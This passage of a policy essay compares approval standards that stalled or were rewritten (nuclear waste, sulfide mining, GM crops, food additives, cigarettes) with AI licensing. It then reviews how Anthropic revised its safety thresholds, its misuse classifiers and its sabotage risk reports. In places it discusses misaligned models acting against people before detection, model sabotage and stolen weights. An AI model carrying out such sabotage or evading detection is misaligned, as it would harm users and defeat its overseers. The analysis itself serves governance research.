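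No utility could meet the standard on its own, because permanent disposal is the federal government's responsibility. Officials at first expected an answer fairly soon. In January 1978 the commission reported that it could not yet make the finding. When three utilities asked it to reconsider, it replied that the report was only advisory and that it would keep accepting applications. In the reply, which Ryan sent to federal nuclear regulators (*California Energy Commission Order Denying Petition*, 1978), the commission also predicted significant developments in the near future, including federal standards by 1979 and an experimental disposal site in the 1980s.

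Federal law later required the government to start taking spent fuel from power plants by 1998. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the permanent site, but technical, legal and managerial problems held up the project. The United States opened a disposal site for defence waste, but that site does not accept commercial fuel. The Energy Commission has never made the finding, according to *AB 1757* (2026), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Natural Resources of a bill to exempt very small reactors.

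The law soon blocked Sundesert, a nuclear plant that San Diego Gas & Electric wanted to build in the desert near Blythe, on land it had bought in 1975, before the law existed. In May 1978, Hutchison's *California may drop nuclear-power plans* reported that the state senate had voted 21 to 10 in January to exempt the plant, but an Assembly committee had rejected the exemption by nine votes to four. Hutchison thought coal from other states was the most likely alternative. If California's utilities did burn more coal as a result, the halt reduced the danger from nuclear power but increased the danger from coal.

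Two other utilities, Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison, sued the state, and the case reached the Supreme Court. In its 1983 opinion, published by FindLaw, the court agreed with the utilities that nuclear safety was a federal matter, and it rejected the argument that a state may forbid new plants until the federal government satisfies its safety concerns. But it upheld the law because California said the law's purpose was economic. Without permanent disposal, plants might run out of storage space and have to shut down, which would make them a poor investment. The justices chose not to investigate whether this was the legislators' real motive. They also saw no conflict with the federal regulator, which was still licensing reactors, because a finding that a plant is safe does not oblige anyone to build it.

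The same issue could arise with AI. If Congress put AI safety under exclusive federal control, a state that wanted to keep its own approval rule might have to defend it on economic or other non-safety grounds, whatever its real reasons were.

Congress came close to ending California's halt by declaring the standard met. In 1982 the Senate adopted an amendment under which a new federal waste law would itself satisfy any legal requirement for an approved disposal technology, although nobody had licensed a permanent site. The House removed the wording so that the law would not override the states.

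The moratorium has lasted 50 years, but its cost is hard to estimate. Utilities lost what they had spent on planning, which for Pacific Gas & Electric came to at least $10 million before it could give notice of an application. It is less clear whether customers lost cheap electricity. The Assembly committee's staff point out that nuclear power also did poorly in states without such a law, because plants were expensive and financially risky. The committee has a reason to favor this argument, since it rejected bills to repeal or relax the moratorium in 2007, 2008, 2009 and 2023 and let another die without a hearing in 2025. Even so, the comparison with other states suggests that the moratorium lasted partly because few companies wanted to build.

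The law also made its own drawbacks harder to measure. *AB 2647* (2026), by the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, quotes Assemblymember Lisa Calderon as saying that state agencies left new nuclear plants out of their 2021 models of a zero-carbon grid because of the moratorium.

Bloomberg Government's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026) reported that California aims to get all its electricity from zero-carbon sources by 2045 and that AI is driving up demand for power. In February 2026 Calderon introduced a bill to let the state approve advanced reactors. Legislators amended it to require only a study, and the Assembly then passed it by 71 votes to 1, according to GovBuddy's *Assembly Bill No. 2647* (2026). Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September. The Energy Commission has until January 2028 to finish the study, and the moratorium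 remains in force.

Penn (2026) reports in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* that legislators are now much less worried about storing spent fuel than about meeting their clean-energy goals. Nobody has solved the disposal problem, but more legislators are willing to consider new plants anyway.

### Metal mines in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's "prove it first" law of 1998 covered mines in sulfide ores, which can react with air and water to produce acid that pollutes streams and groundwater. To get a permit, a company had to point to a sulfide mine elsewhere that had operated for ten years without polluting water, and one that had been closed for ten years without polluting water. The law passed the state senate 29 to 3 and the Assembly 91 to 6, according to the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported it.

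The state's Department of Natural Resources, or Wisconsin DNR, made the test easier to satisfy by deciding that a company could use a different mine for each of its two parts. But the statute, the Wisconsin Legislature's *Moratorium on issuance of permits for mining of sulfide ore bodies*, defined pollution broadly. If a mine had damaged the environment and its owner had agreed to take corrective action, that counted as a violation even if the owner never admitted liability.

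A safer new design also did little to help a company pass the test. If a mine with such a design had opened elsewhere in 1998, run for ten years and then closed, it could not have met both parts of the test until 2018. A similar rule for AI would require years of safe use of a comparable model, but developers replace their leading models within months.

The best-known attempt to pass the test was for the Crandon mine, a proposal to dig up 55 million tons of zinc, copper and lead ore in the north of the state. Local opposition had held up the project since 1976. Its developer, Nicolet Minerals, offered three mines as examples: Cullaton Lake in northern Canada, McLaughlin in California and Sacaton in Arizona.

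Accounts of what happened next differ. George Meyer, a former head of the DNR, told the Wisconsin newspaper Isthmus that the department was about to accept the three mines as examples, though not yet to grant a permit, when the company gave up in 2003. ZNetwork's *Crandon Mine Update, Wisconsin*, written by opponents of the project, says that the mining group BHP Billiton sold Nicolet because the examples could not pass scrutiny. Meyer had opposed the law, but he was better placed than the campaigners to know what officials intended. If he is right, a company could meet the standard, at least on the DNR's generous reading, and the project failed partly for other reasons.

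In 2017 a Republican state senator, Tom Tiffany, proposed repealing Wisconsin's mining moratorium law. He cited the state's Flambeau copper mine as proof that sulfide mining could be safe, WNMU-FM's *Legislator wants to lift Wisconsin mining moratorium* (2017) reported. The Sierra Club's *A Briefing Paper on Why Wisconsin’s Mining Moratorium Law Should Be Preserved* replied that no sulfide mine had ever operated and closed without pollution, and that Flambeau did not qualify. If Tiffany was right about Flambeau, a mining company could have submitted it as evidence under the existing law. The legislature instead repealed the test, which removed the need to settle the dispute over Flambeau.

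The repeal took effect in July 2018. By then the law had effectively blocked mining of metals such as copper, gold and zinc for nearly two decades, according to Axley's *Recent Updates to Wisconsin’s Mining Law Have Taken Effect*. Mining companies lost the chance to develop the deposits, and nearby areas lost possible jobs but avoided the risk of polluted water. Scott Walker, who was governor when the repeal passed, had voted for the law as a member of the Assembly.

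### Genetically modified crops in the European Union

European Union law set out how a company could get approval for a genetically modified crop, and companies applied, but no new crop was approved after October 1998 because officials would not decide. According to a case summary by InforMEA, a database of environmental law, five member states, the European Commission, or both prevented approvals through their actions or failures to act. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe a political decision by member states to withhold approvals until they could agree on stricter rules.

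Applicants could do little about this, because better evidence about a crop would not have produced the new rules any sooner. Nobody had formally adopted the moratorium, so the EU was able to deny that it existed.

The United States, Canada and Argentina, which export such crops, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. In September 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had applied a general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, and that the moratorium had led to undue delay. The WTO set up the panel in August 2003, according to the US trade representative's summary, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. The halt continued until 2004. The panel found undue delay for 24 of the 27 products in the case, according to *Decision on EU Biotech Strengthens WTO Rules Based System*, in which the Global Farmer Network welcomed the ruling on behalf of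 farmers.

The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe. It also did not rule out that a moratorium could be justified in some circumstances, according to the Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*. The panel recommended no action on the moratorium because the EU had already adopted new rules and approved a product. The complaint may have pressured the EU, but the halt had ended two years before the ruling.

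Even after EU approval, some genetically modified crops could not be sold in every member state. Six states had imposed nine national bans on approved crops such as maize and oilseed rape, although EU scientific committees had judged the risks acceptable. A World Trade Organization panel found that these bans were not based on proper risk assessments.

Exporters and seed companies bore much of the cost. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the United States also argued that the moratorium had encouraged some developing countries to restrict these crops. This is only weak evidence that one government's refusal can make others more cautious, because the United States was a party to the dispute.

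An AI regulator could delay the test-case model in the same way, by asking for more tests each time the developer completed a set. A legislature could set a deadline, but would then have to decide what happens if officials miss it. Under OpenAI's proposed framework, the developer could then release the model, so a regulator that needed more time to study an ambiguous result would lose its chance to influence the release. If a missed deadline counted as a refusal, the developer would at least have a decision to challenge in court.

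### Flavoured e-cigarettes in the United States

A regulator can also refuse nearly every product of one type without stopping sales of that type. A 2009 law requires FDA approval for new tobacco products, and the agency extended the requirement to e-cigarettes in 2016. The FDA must refuse a product unless the maker shows that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health".

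By January 2025 the FDA had authorised 30 tobacco-flavoured e-cigarettes and four menthol ones, but none that tasted of fruit, sweets or desserts (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The agency had rejected millions of applications for flavoured products, which the law firm Carlton Fields' *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* calls a mass boilerplate denial. Applicants could therefore meet the standard, but apparently not with sweet flavours.

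Two companies sued, arguing that the FDA had demanded, without warning, studies showing that sweet flavours helped people to stop smoking. A federal appeals court agreed that this was unfair. In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned that decision because it found the refusals sufficiently consistent with the FDA's earlier guidance. According to Convenience Store News, the FDA had also called marketing plans important and then failed to consider them. The Supreme Court sent that issue back to the appeals court.

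In a separate opinion, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the FDA had reasonably given companies some flexibility about what evidence to submit (Howe 2025, *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*). This suggests that a US regulator could refuse a whole class of AI models under a broad standard, without first publishing a list of tests that would guarantee approval. However, the FDA was in a stronger position than an AI regulator would be, because it had made factual findings about the powerful effect of flavours, and the court thought the companies' evidence was too weak to cast doubt on those findings. An AI regulator has no comparable findings about how often models that pass every test turn out to be misaligned.

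The refusals did not remove flavoured e-cigarettes from shops. After the ruling, a supporter of the FDA's position called for more enforcement to "clear the market of illegal products", according to Good Morning America's *Unanimous Supreme Court upholds FDA block of flavored vapes*. The companies' lawyer said his clients saw flavoured products as a safe and valuable alternative for smokers trying to quit. If they are right, the refusals deprived some smokers of a way to quit. Companies that obeyed the law lost sales to those that ignored it.

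### Why some halts last

None of the three halts ended because an applicant produced the missing evidence. Wisconsin repealed its test, the EU resumed approvals after changing its rules, and California's moratorium is still in force. Each halt continued by default, and ending it required a majority in a legislature or agreement among several governments.

AI developers would have more influence over when a halt to approvals ended than Californian utilities had, because developers can do alignment research themselves, whereas a utility could not create a national nuclear waste site. But if the research failed, ending the halt would depend on the same political conditions as ending the others.

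| Case | Existing industry | Substitutes | Foreign competition | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California nuclear plants | Four reactors exempt from the ban | Coal, gas, hydropower and later other renewables | Little effect on the state's electricity market | Easy: a plant is large and needs a permit |
| Wisconsin metal mines | Small, with output from the Flambeau mine falling | Metal from other places | Mines elsewhere could supply buyers | Easy: a mine is large and needs a permit |
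| EU genetically modified crops | Conventional farming continued | Conventional crops | Exporting countries complained to the WTO | Companies needed approval to sell or import |
| US flavoured e-cigarettes | Many products already on sale | Approved e-cigarettes and ordinary cigarettes | Not an issue in the court case | Difficult: unauthorised products stayed on sale |

California's exemption for reactors already under way gave the utilities less reason to fight the 1976 law. A similar exemption would be worth less to AI companies, because an exempt model would soon be out of date.

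The three halts were also easier to tolerate because people had substitutes. Californians still had electricity, and European farmers could still grow maize. If an authority refused a new AI model, customers could keep using older ones for most purposes. But pressure to approve the new model would grow if it could do something no older model could, such as design a treatment for a disease.

Foreign competition put little pressure on California, because a new reactor in France would not take customers from the state's utilities. The EU faced a trade complaint, but better maize would not give a rival a military advantage. Officials who refused to license an advanced AI model would have to consider its commercial and military value to other countries, so a halt in one country would probably be harder to sustain than any of these bans.

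How easily officials could enforce the rule would depend on which activity needed a licence. An unlicensed training run in a huge data centre might be almost as hard to hide as an unauthorised mine. But if somebody stole or published the weights of a model that had been refused a licence, officials would have at least as much trouble stopping people from using it as the FDA has had with flavoured e-cigarettes.

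## Approval rules that were changed when nobody could meet them

Some strict approval rules did not cause a lasting halt because government bodies changed what the rules required. This happened in the United States with nuclear waste, cigarettes and food additives that cause cancer. Agencies reinterpreted a law, Congress exempted a product, a regulator accepted a forecast instead of proof, and the Supreme Court decided that a law did not cover a product. Officials who could not show that the test-case model was safe, but did not want to refuse it, could seek any of these four changes.

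### Food additives that cause cancer

Under the Delaney Clause of 1958, officials cannot treat a food additive as safe if they find that it causes cancer in people or animals. Congressman James Delaney proposed it after the FDA allowed small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. According to *Les v. Reilly* (1992), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, he wanted the door to carcinogens in food "slammed shut and locked". Scientists had told Congress that they could not determine a safe dose of a carcinogen, so the clause made no exception for small doses.

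Congress put almost the same words into a 1960 law on colourings. Some scientists had suggested letting officials approve tiny amounts that experts thought were probably harmless, but a House committee rejected the idea. The health secretary, Arthur Flemming, said that if science ever found a sound way to set safe doses, his department would ask Congress for permission to use it. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, relied heavily on this history in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987).

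The rule became harder to meet as testing improved. According to figures the cosmetics industry gave the court, scientists in 1958 knew of four substances that caused cancer in humans. By 1978 they knew of 37, and of more than 500 that caused it in animals. Chemists also learned to detect much smaller traces. The wording had not changed, but the rule could now bar many more products. A law that barred any AI model found to have a dangerous capability would also become harder to meet, because evaluators keep getting better at drawing out what a model can do.

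The first major test came in 1977, when the FDA proposed banning saccharin after a study found more cancer in rats that ate it. Saccharin was then the only calorie-free sweetener available to Americans, and the proposal was very unpopular. The U.S. Congress' *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* (1977) barred the FDA for 18 months from restricting saccharin based on studies it already had. A new study could still have justified a ban.

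Congress acknowledged saccharin's failure by making manufacturers print a warning that the sweetener "has been determined to cause cancer in laboratory animals". It also ordered research into saccharin and into whether food law should weigh risks against benefits. It renewed the exemption in *Public Law 96-273* (1980) and the *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act Amendment of 1981* (1981). The FDA withdrew its proposed ban in 1991 because of newer studies. In December 2000 Congress repealed the act's provisions on distributing information about saccharin's health risks, according to OpenJurist's *21 U.S.C. § 343a*.

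Congress turned out to be right about saccharin, but it did not know that in 1977. It could reasonably wait for better evidence because any harm would have built up slowly, and the FDA could have taken saccharin off the market later. If legislators exempted a popular AI model and were wrong, they might not be able to correct the mistake.

### Agencies that tried to ignore trivial risks

The FDA also looked for flexibility within the law. Richard Cooper, the agency's chief counsel from 1977 to 1979, describes in *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* how a series of steps made the agency more confident in calculating the size of a cancer risk instead of asking only whether there was one.

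Courts accepted some of these steps. In 1979 the D.C. Circuit held that the FDA could decide a chemical was not a food additive if only a negligible amount of it moved from a plastic bottle into a drink. Nobody in that case had argued that the chemical caused cancer. In 1984 another appeals court let the FDA approve the dye Green No. 5, which contained a carcinogenic impurity, because the dye as a whole had not caused cancer in animals. An AI regulator might similarly decide that a dangerous ability belonged to a tool connected to a model, and approve the model without the tool.

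In August 1986 the FDA approved two cosmetic dyes that it had found to cause cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had put a user's lifetime risk of cancer at no more than one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and one in nine million for Red No. 19. The FDA called these risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk". It claimed an inherent power to ignore them and said it would generally do the same for any lifetime risk below one in a million.

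If 250 million people had used each dye, these worst-case estimates would imply about 0.013 cancers from Orange No. 17 and 28 from Red No. 19 over their lifetimes. A product at the FDA's general limit could cause 250 in the same number of people.

The agency openly acknowledged that in the past it would probably have refused Orange No. 17 without further discussion, and that a strictly literal reading of the law forbade both approvals. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued.

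The judges assumed that the risk figures were correct and agreed that the risks were trivial. They pointed out that the ban might make people less safe, because a manufacturer could replace a carcinogenic dye with one that was more dangerous in some other way. They still ruled against the FDA, "with some reluctance". Congress had told the agency to weigh several factors for other hazards, but for cancer it had written a simple rule that the agency must not approve a dye that causes it.

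After the litigation began, the FDA also made the less candid argument that "induce cancer" was a technical term that required a regulatory judgement, so a dye could cause cancer in rats without "inducing" it in the legal sense. The judges rejected this too, because the agency's earlier notices had plainly found that the dyes induced cancer. They wrote that if the rule had bad results, the FDA should ask Congress to change it: "That moment may well have arrived, but we cannot provide the desired escape."

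The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried the same approach with pesticides. In October 1988 it listed benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin among substances that cause cancer, but kept the rules allowing their residues in processed food because it considered the risk negligible. According to Congress's auditors at the GAO, the EPA generally used "negligible" to mean a lifetime risk of one in a million or less. The EPA admitted that this was a new interpretation and that officials had enforced the clause literally for 30 years.

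The EPA had a good policy argument. A National Academy of Sciences study had suggested that strict enforcement could ban some pesticides while leaving more dangerous ones in use, because the clause did not apply to residues on raw food. In July 1992 the Ninth Circuit nevertheless set aside the EPA's decision, holding that any change was "for Congress to direct".

The EPA's loss in court did not immediately remove the pesticides. The agency proposed to withdraw its approvals for processed food, but the GAO found in 1994 that it had not yet withdrawn the matching approvals for raw food, although its own policy required it to. The EPA also invited comments on a petition to abandon that policy. Abandoning it would have limited the ruling's effect. In October 1995, the Justice Department ruled out a looser reading of an exception for farm animal drugs that leave "no residue" in meat. It concluded,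 in an opinion reproduced by the Medical and Public Health Law Site (1995), that the FDA could not find "no residue" when a test had detected one, however small the risk.

Congress changed the rule for pesticides in 1996. Officials must now find a "reasonable certainty" that residues will do no harm, whether the food is raw or processed. The old clause still applies to other food additives and to colourings.

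A pesticide can pass or fail the new test because toxicologists can measure how much of it people eat and estimate the effect of that dose from animal tests at much higher doses. AI researchers have no accepted way to make a similar estimate from a model's test results. If Congress required "reasonable certainty" that the test-case model would do no harm, officials could not reliably decide whether it met the standard.

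### A repository that was always expected

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had more freedom because it had largely written its own condition. In 1977 it refused an environmental group's request to stop licensing reactors until the commission had determined that their waste could be disposed of safely. But it promised not to keep licensing reactors unless it had "reasonable confidence" that safe disposal would come "in due course". California's law, by contrast, required a technology that had already been demonstrated.

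Two years later the D.C. Circuit told the commission to consider two plants, Vermont Yankee and Prairie Island, whose licences were due to expire in 2007 and 2009. The judges wanted to know whether another site would be ready to take the spent fuel by then and, if not, whether the fuel could safely stay at the plants. In 1984 the commission replied that it had "reasonable assurance" that an underground repository would be available by 2007–2009. A footnote in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2014) confirms that these dates matched the expiry of the two licences, which is a reason to doubt that they came from an engineering schedule alone.

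The forecast then moved:

| Decision | When a repository would be available | How long fuel could stay in storage after a reactor's licence ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 2007–2009 | At least 30 years |
| 1990 | First quarter of the 21st century | At least 30 years, counted from the end of any renewed licence |
| 2010 | "When necessary" | At least 60 years |
| 2014 | No date in the rule | The commission studied 60 years, 160 years and forever |

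In 1984 the commission expected to wait at most 25 years for a repository, and in 1990 it expected to wait up to 35. By 2014 it was citing an Energy Department plan to have one in 2048, which was 34 years away. The 35 years expected in 1990 have now passed without a repository for commercial fuel.

In 2010 the commission replaced its deadline for a repository with the words "when necessary," which removed the risk of missing another date. That same year, the Energy Department withdrew its application to build a repository at Yucca Mountain, the only active project. Under the new wording, nobody could show that a repository was late without first agreeing on when it became necessary.

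Four states, a Native American community and several environmental groups sued, and the D.C. Circuit threw out the 2010 decision in *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012). The judges observed that the commission apparently had no long-term plan "other than hoping for a geologic repository". They objected that the commission had not examined what would happen if a repository never opened, because environmental law requires an agency to examine both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. They did not hold that reactors needed a repository before they could get a licence.

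Two of the court's other criticisms would also apply to AI. The commission had argued that leaks from storage pools would be harmless because past leaks had been. The judges replied that the past leaks might have been harmless because of conditions at particular sites, or through "sheer luck". They also said the commission could not assume that leaks wouldn't happen just because it was monitoring the plants. A regulator who approved the test-case model because earlier models had caused no catastrophe, or because its developer was monitoring it, would be making the same two arguments.

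On 7 August 2012 the commission stopped issuing final licences that depended on the rejected decision, though its staff kept reviewing applications. The suspension lasted about 26 months. It did not shut down any reactor that already had a licence, which made it much easier to tolerate than a general halt would have been.

The commission ended the suspension by publishing the study the court had asked for. It still thought a repository would probably open within 60 years of the end of a reactor's licence. But it also considered what would happen if none ever opened: operators would move the fuel into dry casks and replace the casks about once a century. It rated most of the environmental effects "small", its lowest category. The new rule contained no finding about when, or whether, a repository would be available. It took effect on 20 October 2014, and within days the commission had extended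 the Limerick plant's licence by 20 years (Dillon, 2014, *NRC Rule for Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel Takes Effect*).

The states and environmental groups sued again and lost in the D.C. Circuit's *State of New York v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016). The judges accepted a qualitative description of how likely it was that no repository would open, and the assumption that somebody would look after the waste forever. The commission had conceded that the results would be "catastrophic" if nobody did, but it considered this a remote possibility. The judges told opponents of the policy to take their concerns to Congress.

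The commission made each change in public, and anyone who compared the decisions could see the date move. It also had some evidence for its decisions, since casks had worked well for years and most specialists agreed that existing technology could bury waste deep underground. The obstacles were mainly political. Yet in 1977 the condition for licensing had been that the waste would be disposed of, and by 2014 the commission was prepared to license reactors after studying what would happen if it never was.

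An AI authority could similarly find "reasonable assurance" that researchers will learn to check a model's goals by the time it becomes necessary, and license models in the meantime. This forecast would be weaker than the one about waste, because nobody has shown that such a method is possible. Waiting would also be more dangerous, because a misaligned model could act against people before they had a way to detect the misalignment, while spent fuel stays in its cask, where inspectors can measure a leak.

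Each approval would also make the problem bigger, as it does with nuclear power, where every licensed reactor adds to the stock of spent fuel. The 2012 ruling put that stock at up to 150,000 metric tons by 2050. As more AI models were licensed, more users and businesses would depend on them, and a later authority would find it harder to withdraw all the models if the forecast proved wrong.

### Cigarettes and a law they could not satisfy

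The FDA told Congress for decades that it had no power over ordinary cigarettes. In 1996 it reversed its position, deciding that nicotine was a drug and that a cigarette was a device for delivering it. It then issued rules to keep children from starting to smoke. For example, shops could not sell cigarettes to anyone under 18, and most printed advertisements had to be plain black text. The FDA did not try to ban cigarettes for adults.

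Tobacco companies sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four, according to the O'Connor Institute's *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation*. The majority's reasoning, reproduced with notes for students in LSU Law's *Reading a case closely*, went as follows:

- The law requires the FDA to have reasonable assurance that any drug or device it allows on the market is safe for its intended use.
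- The FDA had found that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year, so it could never have that assurance about cigarettes.
- If the law covered cigarettes, the FDA would therefore have to ban them.
- Congress had passed six laws on tobacco and health since 1965, dealing with matters such as warning labels and advertising, and all of them assumed that cigarettes would stay on sale.
- Congress therefore could not have meant the drug law to cover cigarettes: "they simply do not fit."

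The FDA had tried to avoid this conclusion by redefining "safe". It admitted that tobacco was "unsafe, as that term is conventionally understood", but argued that a ban would be dangerous too. Millions of addicted smokers would suffer withdrawal, and criminals might sell them something worse. It reasoned that cigarettes could legally count as safe because keeping them on sale was better for public health than banning them.

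The majority replied that the legal test was whether the product's benefits to its users outweighed its risks to them, while the FDA was comparing the results of two government policies. Justice Breyer, in dissent, thought it perverse to read the law as requiring a ban on dangerous products, and compared cigarettes with toxic cancer drugs that the FDA approves. The majority answered that cancer drugs can be worth the risk to some patients, whereas the FDA had found no use for which cigarettes were safe.

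Because cigarettes were too dangerous to meet the standard, the ruling barred the FDA from regulating them at all and struck down even its modest rules to protect children.

An AI regulator might well want to argue as the FDA did. In the earlier calculation about foreign rivals, the highest acceptable risk rose from 0.5% to 2.5% because refusing a license would not stop a rival from releasing a similar model. Like the FDA's argument, that calculation compares two policies and does not establish whether the model itself is safe. If a statute required the model to be safe, a court could reject the comparison for the same reason. The comparison would be easier to defend under a statute that required officials to weigh all the consequences of approval.

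A court could also rule that an approval law does not cover AI, most likely if an agency tried to apply an older product-safety law that would force it to ban every advanced model. If Congress had since passed a law that only required developers to publish their test results, developers could cite it as evidence that Congress expected the models to stay on sale. That argument would be much harder to make against a new licensing law that named advanced AI.

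Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco in 2009, as Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson* notes. Makers of new tobacco products must show that selling them would be appropriate for the protection of public health. The FDA later refused flavoured e-cigarettes under this standard, which is much closer to the comparison the Supreme Court had rejected. Nobody had found a way to make cigarettes safe, and Congress openly replaced the safety requirement with one that some tobacco products could meet.

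### When a changed standard was a reasonable correction

The courts' decisions are a poor guide to which changes were sensible, because judges were deciding how much freedom Congress had given each agency. They blocked the approval of a dye with a cancer risk of one in 19 billion because the Delaney Clause gave officials no choice once they found that an additive caused cancer. The nuclear commission only had to study the environmental effects properly, so judges allowed its rule even though it relied on people guarding nuclear waste forever.

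If an AI licensing law used terms such as "acceptable" or "reasonable assurance", officials could lower the standard on their own, whereas with a flat prohibition they would have to ask the legislature to change it. Courts have also become less willing to accept an agency's reading of an unclear law, and in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to such readings simply because the law is ambiguous.

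A flat prohibition has a serious drawback, because legislatures are slow to change it. Congress took nine years after the ruling on dyes to replace the Delaney Clause for pesticides, and has never replaced it for colourings. AI companies replace their leading models within months. A regulator bound by a rule that everyone agreed was mistaken would face great pressure to find a way around it, as the FDA and the EPA did.

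The strongest reason to change a standard is new knowledge about the product. In 1958, scientists could not estimate the risk from a tiny dose of a carcinogen, but by 1986 government scientists were prepared to do so. The FDA was then relying on the sort of knowledge that Congress had said might justify a change, although the agency had no authority to make the change itself. The nuclear commission had no comparable reason for writing "when necessary" in 2010. It had learned mainly that its earlier dates were wrong, and it replaced them with a forecast that had no date and so could not be proved wrong.

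The same test could separate a reasonable correction from a disguised one in AI. Suppose auditors caught nearly all the deliberately misaligned models in the blind trial suggested earlier, including kinds of misalignment they had not expected. An authority that had demanded proof of alignment could then fairly accept a low estimated risk instead. But if it declared a model "aligned" once it passed every known test, the test-case model would qualify without anyone having learned more about its goals. That would resemble the FDA's claim that a dye could cause cancer without inducing it.

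A government may sometimes decide to approve a product before it has the evidence, as Congress did with saccharin, but it can still say that the evidence is missing. A legislature could exempt an AI model for a fixed period, require its developer to tell every user that nobody has shown the model to be aligned, and pay for research in the meantime. The time limit would need to be enforced, however. Saccharin's first exemption ran out in May 1979 and Congress did not renew it until June 1980, but the sweetener stayed on sale throughout.

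## What AI companies did when they reached their own thresholds

AI companies have written their own safety rules since 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy, and 11 other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) commentary by Williams and Freund. Several companies have had to decide what to do when a model reached a limit they had set, or when they could no longer show that it was below the limit. They could rewrite their rules whenever they liked, but their decisions are the longest record of what developers do once they can no longer argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

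### A biological threshold that Anthropic could not rule out

Anthropic's policy originally committed the company to having stricter safeguards in place if a model passed a capability threshold. The company called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them.

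Anthropic began changing these promises before any model had reached the thresholds. The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company downgraded the threshold for models able to copy themselves and survive without help. Reaching that threshold had automatically required stronger safeguards, but would now only prompt more testing, because Anthropic had decided that the ability was less dangerous than it first thought. The company also dropped a fixed safety margin that allowed for a sixfold increase in scale, saying that nobody could predict how large the margin should be.

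The same revision also made the policy stricter by requiring Anthropic to make an affirmative case that each model was far enough below the thresholds. In effect, the company had to produce an inability argument or strengthen its safeguards.

In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, which was the company's threshold for stronger safeguards. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this, but because it could not rule it out, it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards. These included separate AI systems, called classifiers, that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. They also included stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

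Eight days before the release, Anthropic made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet. Until then the standard had explicitly excluded only the most sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 of the policy excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen if somebody got around the classifiers than if an employee stole the weights. That argument is reasonable for this danger, but the company relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it, and outsiders could not tell whether it would have met the older version.

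Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead it ended up in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could not argue that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. It then supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial finished.

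A licensing authority with the same evidence might have had to refuse the model. Anthropic could go ahead because its own rule allowed it to replace the inability argument with an argument about controlling users, which it could test by having people attack the classifiers. This approach was harder to apply to the next threshold that Anthropic struggled to rule out.

### A research threshold that became a matter of judgement

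Anthropic's policy in force in 2025 set a threshold, called AI R&D-4, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to write a document identifying the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. Anthropic could not have made this case with classifiers that screen users' requests, because the case concerned the model's own conduct.

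On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Rather than rely on these assessments alone, it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The company therefore wrote much of the argument that crossing the threshold would have required, without having to decide that the model had crossed it.

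Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the AI R&D-4 threshold and the duty attached to it. The only remaining research threshold was much higher and applied to models that dramatically accelerated AI progress. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic no longer promises to produce an affirmative case at the lower level, though its new risk reports may include some of the same material.

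In the first of those reports, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed this argument and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, but the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on this evidence alone, but accepted it because later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not automate research.

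METR thus agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's inability argument but thought the evidence could not support it. A licensing authority that judged applications on their evidence would have had to reject this one or wait a few months for someone else to test the model.

### The end of the commitment to pause

Version 3.0 also removed the best-known part of the policy. Anthropic had described the earlier versions as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many people took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

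The commitment always had an exception. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival whose AI was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the broader 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

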